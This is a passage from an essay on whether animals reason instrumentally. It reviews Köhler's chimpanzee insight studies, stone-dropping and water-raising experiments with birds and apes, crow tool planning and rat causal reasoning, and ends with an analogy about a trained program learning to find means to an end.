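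Köhler argued against the theory that a solution consists of movements that come naturally to the animal and happen to occur in a useful order. On this theory, one useful movement does not make the next any more likely to follow than a useless one, and the animal repeats the series later only because it once ended in success. Köhler replied that his chimpanzees seldom made random movements while they were trying to get the food. They made whole attempts, most of which made some sense even when they failed. His criterion of insight was therefore that the animal produce a complete solution all at once and "with reference to the whole lay-out of the field".

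This criterion combines an observation with an explanation, and either can be true without the other. Observers can see on film whether a solution is complete, meaning that the animal carries it out without interruption. Saying that the animal produced it "with reference to" the layout is a claim about why the animal acted as it did.

Köhler cited the apes' pauses as support for that claim. A colleague who favoured the chance theory came to see the apes and watched Sultan make three attempts at a problem. Sultan then stopped and slowly scratched his head, moving only his eyes and head as he looked over the whole scene. The visitor found this more impressive than anything else. But Epstein's pigeons also looked back and forth between the box and the banana before they pushed the box, and competition between two trained responses may be enough to explain this.

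The chimpanzees' mistakes are more informative than their pauses. They soon thought of putting a second box on top of the first, but they were so bad at balancing it that they would move a box from a stable position to an unstable one. Köhler said this part of the work really was blind trial and looked quite different from the rest. Rana, one of the less gifted animals, wanted a pole long enough to climb but had only short sticks. She held two end to end, so that they looked like one long stick, and lifted a foot to climb it. When the sticks slipped, she lined them up again.

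Chance movements would be unlikely to produce that mistake repeatedly. Rana seems to have represented a longer stick that was not there and tried to make it. But Köhler concluded that she was guided by how the solution would look and ignored whether it would hold. So an animal can fit its action to the visible layout without understanding how the parts affect one another, and Köhler's criterion does not distinguish this from action based on such understanding. The difference matters for instrumental reasoning because the agent has to represent M as something that would help bring about G.

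### What the animals had learned before

Most of Köhler's chimpanzees were between four and seven years old when he tested them, and the station had opened only in 1912, so they had lived elsewhere for at least a couple of years. He could not know everything they had done with sticks and boxes.

In 1945, the psychologist Herbert Birch examined the effect of experience with sticks on captive chimpanzees. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* reports that only two of them used a stick to rake in food in the first test, but that after three days with access to sticks, every one solved the problem within 20 seconds. Birch concluded that an insightful solution is a new combination of things the animal has already learned to do.

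Someone who saw only the final test would have reported that every animal solved the problem suddenly. The animals may have improved partly because they were trying the problem a second time, but the speed of the change suggests that handling sticks mattered a great deal. Handling the objects may also have mattered on Tenerife, where Koko had played with a box an hour before he first used one and Sultan was playing with the rods when he joined them together.

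The need for prior experience does not make reasoning any less likely. The woman with the paper clip could not have thought of using it if she had never learned that wire is stiff and thin plastic tears. In three days with a stick, a chimpanzee could learn that a stick moves what it touches, which is the kind of fact a reasoner needs. It could also simply become readier to sweep a stick about near interesting objects. Birch's figures show that experience matters, but not whether the chimpanzees had gained this knowledge or only the tendency to sweep.

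### Thorpe's definition and Emery's four marks

Animal researchers most often cite the ethologist William Thorpe's 1956 definition of insight as the "sudden production of a new adaptive response" that the animal did not reach by trying things out. This definition is the source of the behavioural sense of insight. Thorpe also described insight as a sudden reorganisation of experience. Shupe points out that Thorpe, like Köhler, was interested in changes in how the animal perceives the problem, but that later researchers have mostly dropped this part and treated his definition as a description of behaviour.

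In 2013, Nathan Emery, who studies cognition in crows and their relatives, turned the definition into four criteria. The behaviour must be spontaneous, not the result of explicit training or trial and error. It must also be novel (the animal has not done it before) and functional (it is directed at a goal and solves the problem). Finally, the animal must have adapted it from similar, earlier behaviour that nobody trained, rather than merely repeating a learned response.

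Emery used these marks to rule out Epstein's pigeons, which he thought failed all four. He is clearly right that they had been trained, but his claim that their behaviour was not novel is less convincing. He argued that pecking and pushing are things pigeons do, but dragging and climbing are things chimpanzees do, and Koko had already pushed his box about and sat on it. If novelty refers to the combination of actions, both Koko's first solution and the pigeons' solution were novel.

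The marks are also hard to apply without a nearly complete record of the animal's life. Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011), in *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, tested three elephants with food hanging overhead. A seven-year-old male moved a large plastic cube, stood on it and reached the food, with no trial and error beforehand. He later fetched the cube from various places and used it to reach other things. His behaviour seems to have all four marks, and because he fetched the cube from different places, he was probably not repeating a fixed sequence of movements. But he could have learned earlier in his seven years that standing on things brings other things within reach, and nobody can rule that out by watching the test.

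Three of Emery's marks concern where the behaviour came from. Meeting them would show that the animal had not simply been taught the solution or stumbled on it. They would not identify the process that produced the solution, and calling that process "insight" does not explain it.

### How psychologists study insight in people

A standard problem in human research is to join nine dots, set out in three rows of three, with four straight lines and without lifting the pencil. People tend to keep their lines inside the square the dots form, though nobody has told them to. The solution needs lines that extend beyond the square.

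Psychologists look for three signs of insight in people who solve such problems. The solver often reaches an impasse, sometimes because she keeps using a method that worked on similar problems, or because an object's usual function hides its other uses. Her view of the problem then changes, much as a drawing of a cube can suddenly seem to face the other way. In the nine-dot problem, she drops a rule she had imposed on herself. Finally, the answer comes with a surprising and usually pleasant "aha". Researchers disagree about whether an impasse is necessary, and recent work suggests that full impasses are less common than they had thought. Many researchers treat the "aha" as essential.

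In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate, at short intervals while they worked on problems, how close they felt to a solution. The ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but stayed fairly flat on insight problems until the answer came. Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this difference in experience.

Solvers may make progress that they can't feel, and their ratings would miss it. Neuroscientists have recorded electrical activity and blood flow in people's brains before and during moments of insight. *The Aha! Moment*, a review of that work, concludes that an insight is the culmination of a series of brain states and processes, even when it seems disconnected from the person's preceding thoughts. So even in people, a solution that feels sudden may have taken some time to develop.

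Ormerod and Ross raise the further objection that it is circular to treat the feeling of insight as evidence that a person solved a problem by insight. They think researchers have begun to study what it is like to have an insight and neglected how people solve the problems. The complaint is fair, and it applies in a different form to the animal research, where investigators have often inferred insight from the lack of visible trial and error and then used insight to explain that lack.

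### Are these the same thing?

Shupe argues that the two groups of researchers are studying different things under one name. To show the problem, Shupe invents "visi-sodic memory", a capacity defined as vision in humans and memory for past events in other animals such as snakes. Nobody could learn anything about human vision by studying visi-sodic memory in snakes. By contrast, we can say what vision is without mentioning either species, even though human and snake eyes are built differently and need different tests. Shupe doubts that anyone can do the same for insight.

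When animal researchers deny that a solution was insightful, they usually explain it by association instead. But some psychologists explain human insight by association too, as a chain of links in memory that leads to the answer without the person being aware of it. The flat ratings fit this explanation fairly well, since people can usually follow their own deliberate reasoning. Both fields once assumed that insight could not be associative. Psychologists studying human insight began to question this in the second half of the twentieth century, when few people were studying insight in animals. The animal researchers who revived the subject in the 1990s largely kept the old assumption. Shupe does not treat this argument as decisive, because some psychologists still think that human insight involves deliberate thought.

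The man with the cane, who fetched a chair to reach his pancake mix, is a more serious problem for treating a sudden solution as evidence of insight. His solution would count as insight under Thorpe's definition, because it was new and he carried it out quickly and smoothly once he had decided on it. A psychologist who studies people would disagree, because the man was never stuck. Although he had not thought of the chair at first, he had not ruled it out, so he had no mistaken assumption to give up.

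If he had rated how close he was to a solution, the ratings would presumably have risen step by step, from "I need something to stand on" to "a chair would do". Someone watching through the kitchen window would have seen him only stand still and then walk off to get a chair, so the solution would have looked sudden even though he reached it gradually. Köhler was in the same position as that observer, as is anyone who studies an animal that cannot report its thoughts.

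Shupe then claims that most animals credited with insight would be like this man. When their first efforts fail, they attend to how the things in front of them affect one another and work out what to do. Researchers who call such behaviour insightful often describe it this way. In a 2022 study of orangutans, for instance, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues wrote that insight depends on the animal having some understanding of the problem's causal relations before it acts. If so, causal understanding explains the behaviour, and the word "insight" adds very little. Shupe recommends treating these experiments as research on means-end reasoning.

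This seems right about the word, but I would put less weight on the prediction about how the animals feel, which nobody can currently check. Sultan's rush to the bars after an hour of failure with the bamboo rods looks much more like human insight than fetching the chair does. The new name also does not improve the evidence, because if suddenness cannot distinguish insight from a combination of trained responses, it cannot distinguish means-end reasoning from one either. Shupe's argument that some animals do reason relies on the details of particular experiments, especially those in which animals raise the water level to reach floating food.

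Sara Shettleworth, a comparative psychologist, had earlier argued that asking whether animals have insight is a category mistake, because it treats an everyday idea as if it were a single mental capacity. Her model was research on the evolution of language, where researchers have largely stopped asking whether animals can learn language and instead study particular components, such as how songbirds learn their songs. Shupe follows her but treats one component, means-end reasoning, as special.

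### The case for keeping the term

Other researchers still apply "insight" to people and animals alike. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* draws on Robert Weisberg's view that insight depends on consciously rearranging the information about a problem until the solution is plain. It cites children of seven and older, who usually think of bending a hook suddenly, and primates and large-brained birds, which rarely fail at such a task once they have solved it. Thorndike looked for the same lack of later failures in his curves, but he pointed out that it could also appear when an animal learns a simple act from one lucky success.

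A more promising defence would replace the behavioural marks with something researchers could measure in any species. Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg propose this in *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* (2021). They observe that brain imaging has begun to reveal the mechanisms of human insight, whereas animal researchers still infer mental processes from success at tasks. They want animal research to use findings from neuroscience. If the same process preceded sudden solutions in people and in monkeys, researchers could describe insight without mentioning either species, and Shupe's main objection would be much weaker.

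Identifying insight from brain recordings is harder in animals than in people, who can report when they have had one. Neuroscientists would have to find a signal that reliably accompanies those reports, then look for it in animals. This may be feasible in apes and monkeys, but bird brains lack the layered cortex of mammals, so we can't expect the signal to look the same in a crow.

Even a perfect signal of insight would not settle whether an animal reasoned instrumentally, because each can occur without the other. *The Aha! Moment* counts suddenly getting a joke or seeing an ambiguous picture in a new way as insight, but someone who gets a joke is not bringing about a means to anything. The man with the cane used a chair as a means without any insight in the human sense. An "aha" recorded in Sultan's brain would therefore be evidence about how the answer came to him, but not about whether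 he understood what the joined rods were for.

### How much does suddenness add?

A sudden solution is evidence for reasoning to the extent that it is more likely if the animal reasons than if it does something else. Some invented numbers make this easier to see. Suppose that an animal has just solved a new problem, and that we consider three explanations equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that a solution by reasoning looks sudden 60% of the time, since a reasoner may need to try things out or may change its mind. A solution by trial and error looks sudden only 5% of the time, when the animal is lucky at once. A new combination of practised responses, like that of Epstein's pigeons, looks sudden as often as reasoning does. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

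| Explanation | Before looking at the timing | If the solution is sudden | If the solution is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 33% | 48% | 23% |
| Trial and error | 33% | 4% | 54% |
| Combination of practised responses | 33% | 48% | 23% |

For example, the 48% for reasoning is 0.6 divided by the sum of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.6. A sudden solution almost rules out trial and error, but it doesn't distinguish reasoning from a combination of practised responses. To distinguish them, an experimenter has to know what the animal has practised, or give it a problem in which the practised responses would lead to the wrong action.

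The numbers would be different for other animals and tasks. If feedback from each movement can guide an animal to the answer within seconds, as it may when a crow pulls up string, the 5% is far too low and a sudden solution is weaker evidence of reasoning. If the animal has never handled anything like the objects in front of it, it is less likely to have a ready-made combination of responses, so a sudden solution is better evidence.

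A gradual solution makes reasoning only moderately less likely in this example, because an agent that reasons from end to means may still have to try several means and find out why each fails.

Some of the best evidence from Tenerife is of this slow kind. Köhler gave Sultan a wide tube and a wooden board slightly too broad to fit into it. Sultan tried to push the board in and failed. He bit a long splinter off the side of the tube and tried it in the tube's other end, but it was also too big. He then chewed away both edges of the board at one end, trying it in the tube as he went, until it fitted to a depth of about two centimetres. This was too shallow to stop the tube falling off, so he sharpened the splinter until it held firmly, which gave him a tool long enough to reach the fruit.

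Sultan did not solve this suddenly, and he could see at each stage whether the wood fitted. Köhler suspected he had caught Sultan on an especially good day and would not promise that the test would go as well again. The gnawing wasn't new either, since chimpanzees at the station often sharpened wood to poke people through the bars. But Sultan chewed almost only the end of the board that had to go into the tube, and although he put his teeth to the tube's one good opening several times, he never bit into it.

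## Can animals find a means they were never trained to use?

Sultan could check the fit every time he bit a piece off the board, and nobody had a record of what he had done with wood before Köhler met him. An experimenter can try to avoid both problems by designing a test that an animal can pass by recognising a means, but probably not by practice, luck or watching its own progress.

The experimenter needs to know which actions have earned the animal food before, because a solution that looks new may be an old habit. Bluff, Weir and colleagues, in *Tool-related Cognition in New Caledonian Crows*, point out that nobody knows the complete learning history of any animal except a newborn. They argue that explaining a new solution by unrecorded rewards is therefore as speculative as explaining it by reasoning. Working in a laboratory reduces the problem, but Vonk (2020), in *Twenty Years after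 Folk Physics for Apes*, warns against assuming that a laboratory animal comes to a new task without relevant experience.

Success should also come on the first trial, since by the tenth the animal has had nine chances to learn the answer. During that trial it should get no sign that it is making progress, or it could succeed as the string-pulling crows did, by repeating whatever brought the meat closer. It also helps to change how the parts of the problem affect one another and see whether the animal changes what it does. The experimenter can also offer an object that looks right and has brought the animal just as much food, but cannot work, like the box with a funnel on top that Cook and Fowler gave their pigeons. For 84J, a slab of grey foam beside a new slab of concrete would do, provided he could feel both.

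An animal can fail such tests and still reason, because it may have a mistaken theory of how the tool works. Bluff and colleagues note that a person with a mistaken theory can at least explain it, whereas an animal just gets the task wrong. Passing doesn't prove that an animal reasons, either. Vonk endorses an argument by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and a colleague that no number of controls can separate responses to what an animal perceives from reasoning about more abstract relations. Even if the evidence can't be conclusive, each control makes success less likely under some rival explanation, so success under several controls is stronger evidence of reasoning.

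### Stones in water

In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow drops pebbles into a jug until the water rises to its beak. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery tried this with four captive rooks. They gave each rook a small pile of stones and a tube of water with a worm floating out of reach. All four got the worm, and Yong (2009), in *Confirming Aesop*, reports that two of them, Cook and Fry, succeeded on their first attempt. In further tests the rooks preferred large stones to small ones and tubes of water to tubes of sawdust, and they tended not to reach for the worm until it was close enough.

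However, these rooks had already dropped stones in an earlier experiment, where a single stone dropped into a tube released food at the bottom. Alex Taylor and Russell Gray suggested that the rooks were using the same strategy again. Bird replied, according to 6abc, that the rooks dropped several stones before reaching, and reached for the worm at the top of the tube instead of checking the bottom. This is a weak answer because the rooks could see the worm. A bird that drops one stone out of habit and sees the worm rise has a reason to drop another, and will naturally reach for the worm where it sees it.

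In *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, none of the four crows tested dropped a stone into a tube of water in five trials. The experimenters then put stones on a platform from which they could accidentally fall into the tube. The crows began to drop stones themselves after seeing about 12 accidents on average, only about four of which brought them the food. One bird, Mimic, needed five accidents and a single reward. The crows learned quickly, and may have learned from the rising water as well as from the food, but they did not find the means until they had seen it work.

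Crows that have learned to drop stones into tubes often choose sensibly between tubes and between objects. In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) found that crows preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones and a high water level to a low one. The crows failed a test that required attention to the tube's width, which matters because each stone raises the water only a quarter as far in a tube twice as wide. They also failed with a U-shaped apparatus in which the food floated in a tube too narrow for the stones, and a crow could raise it only by dropping stones into a neighbouring tube connected by a hidden channel.

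Jelbert, Taylor and Gray (2015), in *Investigating animal cognition with the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, describe two simpler explanations that nobody had yet ruled out. One is feedback from the rising food. The other is that a bird may choose sinking objects because it likes handling objects that resemble natural stones. According to *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop’s Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases*, such preferences affect the choices of New Caledonian crows but not those of children.

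Feedback explains most of the crows' successes fairly well. Stones don't raise food that is lying on sand, so a bird would soon stop dropping them there. Feedback explains the results with the U-shaped apparatus less well, because a stone in the connected tube did raise the food, and a bird that simply repeated whatever moved the food should have learned to use that tube. Perhaps the crows expected a stone in one tube to have no effect on the water in another, or perhaps they were watching the tube they had just dropped a stone into. Such an expectation would mean they had some idea of what affects what, but it would not show that they could have used that idea to discover stone-dropping.

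Other birds have not produced stronger evidence. *How Do Children Solve Aesop's Fable?* describes four Eurasian jays that first learned to drop stones into a tube for a reward. Two then learned over 15 trials to choose water over sawdust, and the other two were not interested. Kea also chose water over sand, even when the experimenters coloured the water green. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that the experimenters then changed how the task worked by giving the kea two leaking tubes. One leaked just above the waterline, so stones could not raise the food, while the other leaked only above the height the water needed to reach. The kea did not consistently choose the tube that would work.

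A review of these experiments appeared in *Animal Behaviour* in January 2017. According to dvm360's summary, *Aesop's Fable Experiments Shed Light on How Birds Learn*, birds learn the task by trial and error, and the research does not prove that they understand cause and effect. The summary seems right about how the birds found the solution, but learning during a test doesn't rule out understanding, since children do it too. In *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks*, children aged four to seven appear to learn over five trials which options work.

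### Water for a peanut

Orangutans have raised a floating peanut to within reach without being trained in any part of the solution. In *Raising the level*, Mendes, Hanus and Call (2007) gave five orangutans a clear vertical tube with a peanut floating in a little water near the bottom. On the first trial, all five took water from a drinker, spat it into the tube and got the peanut, using three mouthfuls on average. Here A is a peanut near the bottom of the tube, M is a tube with much more water in it, and G is a peanut within reach.

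Hanus, Mendes and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)*, repeated the test with other apes, some of which faced a completely dry tube. The results varied a great deal:

| Animals | How many got the peanut |
|---|---|
| 5 orangutans at Leipzig Zoo (the 2007 test) | 5 |
| 5 gorillas at Leipzig Zoo | 0 |
| 19 chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, with their usual water dispenser | 0 |
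| 19 chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, mostly the same animals, with a new dispenser as well | 2 |
| 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, with a new dispenser | 5 |
| 10 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia | 0 |

Children also found the problem difficult. In a similar test, 8% of four-year-olds and 58% of eight-year-olds solved it.

The Leipzig chimpanzees spent about ten minutes per trial trying to get the peanut. They pulled and bit the tube, and some fetched water and spat it at the experimenter, but none spat into the tube. Their familiar dispenser may have been part of the problem. When researchers trained one of them, Frodo, to demonstrate the solution, he would take water from a bottle, a hose or a new dispenser, but never from the old one, even when the researchers knocked on it and pointed to it. After they installed a new dispenser for the others, five of the 19 spat into the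 tube, always using water from the new dispenser. Hanus and colleagues suggest that the animals saw the old dispenser only as something to drink from. If so, an ape can overlook a solution out of habit, and its failure is poor evidence that it cannot reason.

Hanus and colleagues tested ten chimpanzees that had solved the problem, six of them only after seeing a demonstration. The chimpanzees spat about seven times as often when the peanut lay at the bottom of the tube, where spitting would help, as when it was stuck to the top or lay on a platform out of reach. So they were not simply spitting at tubes or whenever they couldn't reach food, but they had already obtained peanuts by spitting before this test.

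The transparent tube also let the apes see the peanut rise. BioEd Online's *smart apes spit* reported that it was unclear whether the orangutans had worked out the solution before the first mouthful or only after they saw the water level change. An ape might spit at the peanut just to make contact with it, see it come closer, and keep spitting. In that case, feedback would explain every mouthful after the first.

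Ebel, Schmelz and colleagues (2019), in *Innovative problem solving in great apes*, tested this at a sanctuary in Kenya with 24 chimpanzees that had never seen the task. The tube was opaque and closed at the top, with a small hole near the upper end. Each chimpanzee watched the experimenter drop a peanut in, but could see it again only if it floated almost up to the hole. Each had two ten-minute sessions, and none added water.

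The experimenters then let each chimpanzee take a peanut from a tube that was already full of water, replaced the tube with a dry one, and gave the animal another ten minutes. In the second of two such sessions, a chimpanzee called Jane added water without pausing until she got the peanut. She had never seen anyone pour water into the tube. Two others spat into it but gave up too soon. The experimenters then poured water into the tube while the remaining chimpanzees watched, but none copied them.

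In *Raising the level*, Sebastián-Enesco, Amezcua-Valmala and colleagues (2021) tried the opaque tube on orangutans at Madrid Zoo without giving them hints. Of the two that took part, Dahi got the peanut on his first trial with four mouthfuls of water. On seven later trials with an opaque or clear tube, he took about two and a half minutes on average. Ron failed with the opaque tube and with a dry clear one. He first succeeded when the peanut was already floating in a clear tube, and then succeeded with the dry clear tube too.

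Dahi's success meets more of the controls than any bird's. He had no training, succeeded on his first trial and could not see the peanut rise. But he took 1,446 seconds of a 1,500-second trial, and his four mouthfuls were spread over the last 937. He also hit, pulled, bit or otherwise handled the tube 50 times in that trial. Water stays in the tube, so four mouthfuls would raise the peanut even if he spat them for no particular reason. His later trials don't show whether he understood the water's effect, because spitting had already got him a peanut. Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues urge caution because the sample is so small, and they suggest using rewards that don't float. An ape that understood the water's effect should not spit water into the tube to raise those.

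Feedback seems to matter much less once an ape knows the solution. Nine years after they first solved the clear tube, the Leipzig orangutans solved an opaque one. They may have understood what the two tubes had in common, or just repeated what had worked before.

### Fetching one tool with another

Using a tool to get another tool should be better evidence of instrumental reasoning than using one to get food, because the animal cannot eat what it first obtains. In "Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows" (2007), Taylor and colleagues put meat in a hole too deep for a short stick. A stick long enough to reach the meat lay behind bars, and the crows could get it only by using the short one. Six of seven crows first tried to get the long stick with the short one, and four got the meat on the first trial.

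Taylor and colleagues thought that the crows had reasoned by analogy, treating the long stick as they would treat food that was out of reach. A simpler explanation is that long sticks had led to food so often that the crows wanted them for their own sake. Papineau's primate, which came to want apples, would behave in the same way. A crow that wanted a long stick for its own sake would use a short one to get it even if no meat was available. The crows also came from the wild, so nobody knew how often they had already used one stick to get another.

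Joanna Wimpenny and colleagues examined these possibilities with seven captive crows in "Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows" (2009). The hardest problem required three tools, each needed to get the next. Five crows used tools in sequence, four of them from their first trial, and four repeatedly solved the three-tool problem. Training on each step made success more likely but was not necessary. The crows did not just poke sticks into things at random, but the researchers found no firm evidence of planning or analogical reasoning.

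In these experiments a crow could see the food and the tools as it worked, so each object might have prompted the next action. To prevent this, Gruber and colleagues put each stage of the problem out of sight of the others. The crows also had to avoid an apparatus that held a useless tool, or a useful tool they could not get out. They kept track of where each tool and apparatus was. Taylor (2020), in *Folk Physics for Crows?*, regards this as clear evidence that the species can plan a solution by mental simulation, though he was also one of the experimenters.

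Gruber and colleagues' result makes it very unlikely that the crows were only responding to what lay in front of them. The crows fetched a tool for use elsewhere, a step missing from Cummins-Sebree and Fragaszy's work with capuchins and canes. However, they already knew how each tool worked before the test. If dropping stones has often brought a crow food, it may fetch a stone it remembers seeing because stones have become valuable to it, without considering what this one will do. Hiding the stages shows that the crow remembers them, but a stored value for each tool could still determine which one it fetches.

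### Causes that an animal has only observed

An animal could work out a new means from causes it has observed but never produced. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats can do this in "Causal Reasoning in Rats" (2006). The rats learned in separate sessions that a tone followed a light and that food followed the same light. In a causal graph, arrows run from the light to both the tone and the food. The experimenters then gave the rats a lever. For some rats, each press produced the tone, while others heard the tone regardless of what they did.

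A rat that hears the tone can infer that the light caused it, and so expect food, but a rat that produces the tone by pressing the lever has no reason to infer this. In the graph, the lever press deletes the arrow from the light to the tone, so nothing connects the tone with the food. As this predicts, the rats that produced the tone looked for food less often than the rats that only heard it.

Other rats had learned a chain in which the tone came before the light and the light before the food. Producing the tone should then lead to food just as reliably as hearing it, and these rats looked for food about equally often in both cases. A simple association between tone and food does not explain the contrast, because it should have the same effect whether or not the rat produces the tone.

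Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009) offered another explanation in "'Causal Reasoning' in Rats: A Reappraisal". A rat cannot press a lever and put its nose into a food tray at the same time, so pressing may reduce its visits to the tray whether or not it expects food. The objection is serious because the experimenters had measured the rats' expectations by counting those visits. Pressing did not reduce visits among the rats trained on the chain, which is a problem for this explanation, but those rats may have expected food so strongly that pressing hardly delayed them.

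Kenneth Leising and colleagues (2008) had found that visits fell when the rat's own action produced the tone, but not when some other event came before the tone. They took this to mean that rats treat their actions as interventions. The result also fits Dwyer, Starns and Honey's explanation, because an outside event does not keep a rat busy at the lever.

Even if the rats did infer causes, they did not show that they could use one as a means, because the experiment measured what they expected after a tone, not whether they would produce a tone to get food. Taylor and colleagues looked for that further step in "Of Babies and Birds" (2014). After observing that one event went with another, 24-month-old children performed a new action that brought about the same result, but New Caledonian crows did not. Other researchers disputed this conclusion about crows and their relatives, and Taylor and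 colleagues replied that the evidence was still not conclusive. If the crows' failure is real, it resembles that of the monkeys in Papineau's story, which saw coconuts burst in the fire but did not put any there.

Crows do better when they can learn from their own actions and then face a changed problem. In the trap-tube test, an animal has to pull food out of a horizontal tube without letting it fall into a hole. Three of six New Caledonian crows learned the task. According to Taylor, they still succeeded when the experimenters removed irrelevant features such as the hole's blue rim, and they coped when the tube was upside down and the trap could no longer catch anything. They then solved a problem on a table, which looked quite different but also required them to keep the food away from a hole, a transfer that apes often fail to make.

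The crows failed when the tube had two holes and only the one with a base was a trap. Taylor concludes that they knew food disappears into holes but did not understand that gravity was the reason. Another test suggests a similar limit. Crows that had pushed a platform down with their beaks later dropped objects onto it when it was out of reach, but they showed no preference between heavy objects and ones too light to work it. They seem to have been trying to touch the platform, not to push it down with enough force.

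Povinelli argues that chimpanzees learn regularities but do not explain them by unobservable causes such as force and gravity, and Taylor finds no evidence that crows do either. But the woman with the paper clip could reason instrumentally without a causal law or a true belief, so a crow that drops a feather because it believes that touching the platform releases the food could be doing so too. The trap-tube result is limited as evidence for reasoning because the crows first had to learn the task by practice. Their later successes show that what they learned applied to more than one apparatus, but not that they could have found the solution without that practice.

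### Choosing a tool for later

An animal preparing for the future must choose a means while the goal is out of sight. In "Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering" (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it. They later showed the ravens the box without a stone, then took the box away. An hour after that, they offered the birds a stone among other objects, and 15 minutes later they brought back the box. The ravens usually chose the stone and used it. They also chose it over a small piece of food they could have eaten immediately. In another version, the ravens chose a token that they could exchange for food, even when the exchange was 17 hours away.

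The biologist Johan Lind argued that these choices do not require planning. In "What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?" (2018), he simulated the ravens with a learner that stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of performing an action in a situation. The other, w, is the learned value of a situation itself. If S is the present situation, B an action and S′ the situation that follows, then after each step the learner updates both:

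v(S, B) ← v(S, B) + α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B))

w(S) ← w(S) + α × (u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S))

Here u is the inborn value of a situation, such as having food, and α is the learning rate, which can differ between the two rules. Through the w term, having a stone can become rewarding in itself. A raven that has eaten after using a stone will value picking one up, even when it cannot see the box.

For example, suppose the food in the box is worth 1, both learning rates are 0.5 and all learned values start at 0. During training the raven picks up a stone at the box, drops it in and eats. After five rounds, having a stone is worth about 0.97 and picking one up about 0.81. Now the experimenters offer it a stone, three useless objects worth 0 and a bit of food worth 0.2, with no box in sight. In Lind's model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × v), where β determines how strongly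 the learner favours higher values. If β is 5, the raven takes the stone with probability

exp(4.06) / (exp(4.06) + exp(1) + 3) ≈ 0.91

So the raven gives up the food for a stone about nine times in ten on its first test. The length of the delay before the box returns doesn't affect this choice, because the stone gained its value during training. When the box returns, seeing it with the stone prompts the raven to drop the stone. The raven never represents the box in its absence, so it would make the same choice even if the experimenters had destroyed the box in front of it.

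Lind's simulations reproduced the main patterns in the raven study and in an earlier study of apes that kept tools for later. This leaves open whether ravens have foresight. These tests can't detect it because the stone had earned food and the other objects had not. A better test needs several tools that have all been useful before, only one of which will fit the coming task.

In "New Caledonian Crows Plan for Specific Future Tool Use" (2020), Markus Boeckle and colleagues showed crows an apparatus containing food, offered them five objects five minutes later, and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the right tool for whichever of two apparatuses they had seen, and ignored both previously useful tools and a less valuable food. A single stored value for each tool can't explain this, because the best choice changed with the apparatus. However, the crows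 had already learned the sequence of events and which tool went with which apparatus. Remembering an apparatus might therefore have prompted them to take its tool, just as seeing it would, without any thought of what the tool would do later.

### Which result is hardest to explain?

Jane's success with the opaque tube is the hardest of these results to explain without means-end inference. The crows' choices were more consistent and came from more than one animal, but the crows had used the tools before. As far as anyone knows, Jane had never received a reward for spitting into a tube. She could not see the peanut rising as she worked, so feedback does not explain why she continued. An innate routine is unlikely, because none of the 24 chimpanzees added any water in their first two sessions.

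Jane may have come to like full tubes because she had eaten peanuts from two of them, but she still found a means of getting one. The tube in front of her was dry, so she had to recognise that mouthfuls of water would fill it, and keep adding them without seeing much change.

Jane's uninterrupted effort also looks much less like an accident than Dahi's four mouthfuls in 15 minutes. It could still have been one, because chimpanzees sometimes spit when frustrated, and the three that spat into the tube nearly always did so more than eight minutes into a session. If each of the three had been equally likely to start before or after seeing a full tube, there would have been a 1/8 chance that all three started afterwards. Ebel and colleagues call the evidence weak, and they gave no animal another session once it had succeeded, so nobody knows whether Jane would have done it again.

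A follow-up could let chimpanzees take food from two tubes full of water, one with a peanut floating at the top and the other with a heavier nut on a ledge just below the hole. The experimenters would then drop each kind of food into its own dry, opaque tube with no ledge. The chimpanzees would have gotten food from both full tubes, and they couldn't see any progress in either dry one. A chimpanzee that was only trying to recreate a full tube, or spitting in frustration, should add water to both. One that understood what the water does, and knew that the nut sinks, should add water only to the tube with the peanut.

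## Does a history of conditioning or training rule out reasoning?

Suppose a chimpanzee passes that test, adding water to the tube with the peanut and leaving the sinking nut alone. Whether she recognises water as a means depends on what goes on in her when she uses it. A sceptic might object that she learned everything she knows about water by spilling, splashing and drinking it, and that some of this earned her rewards. That may well be true, but it concerns how she acquired her ability.

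### The same training with different results

Trial and error can produce either a fixed response or a procedure that searches for means. For example, a programmer might want a program to open the locked door of a simulated room. The key to the door is in a locked chest, the key to that chest is in another, and so on back to an open chest. The room also contains chests that don't help the program reach the door key. The program receives a list of which chest holds which key and which lock each key fits. The programmer makes small random changes to the program and keeps those that make it open the door more often.

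If the room is the same every time, this process will probably produce a fixed sequence, such as opening the green chest, then the red one, then the door, without using the list. But if the programmer rearranges the keys before every trial, a fixed sequence will usually fail, and the changes that survive will make the program use the list. It might start from the door, look up the door's key, look up the chest that holds this key, and continue until it reaches an open chest. It would then have a procedure for finding means to an end. It would get the red key only when that helped to open the door, and it would leave the useless chests shut.

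Rearranging the keys doesn't guarantee this result, because a program with enough memory could store an answer for each of the 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible routes through three of the six chests. So the programmer should train the program on routes through up to three chests and test it on a route through five. A program that relies on stored answers has none for this room, but one that works backwards from the door only has to repeat the same steps twice more.

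All of these programs can equally be described as trained by trial and error. Natural selection, which produced human brains, is also a kind of trial and error, since it keeps variations that happen to help. If such an origin ruled out reasoning, no human could reason.

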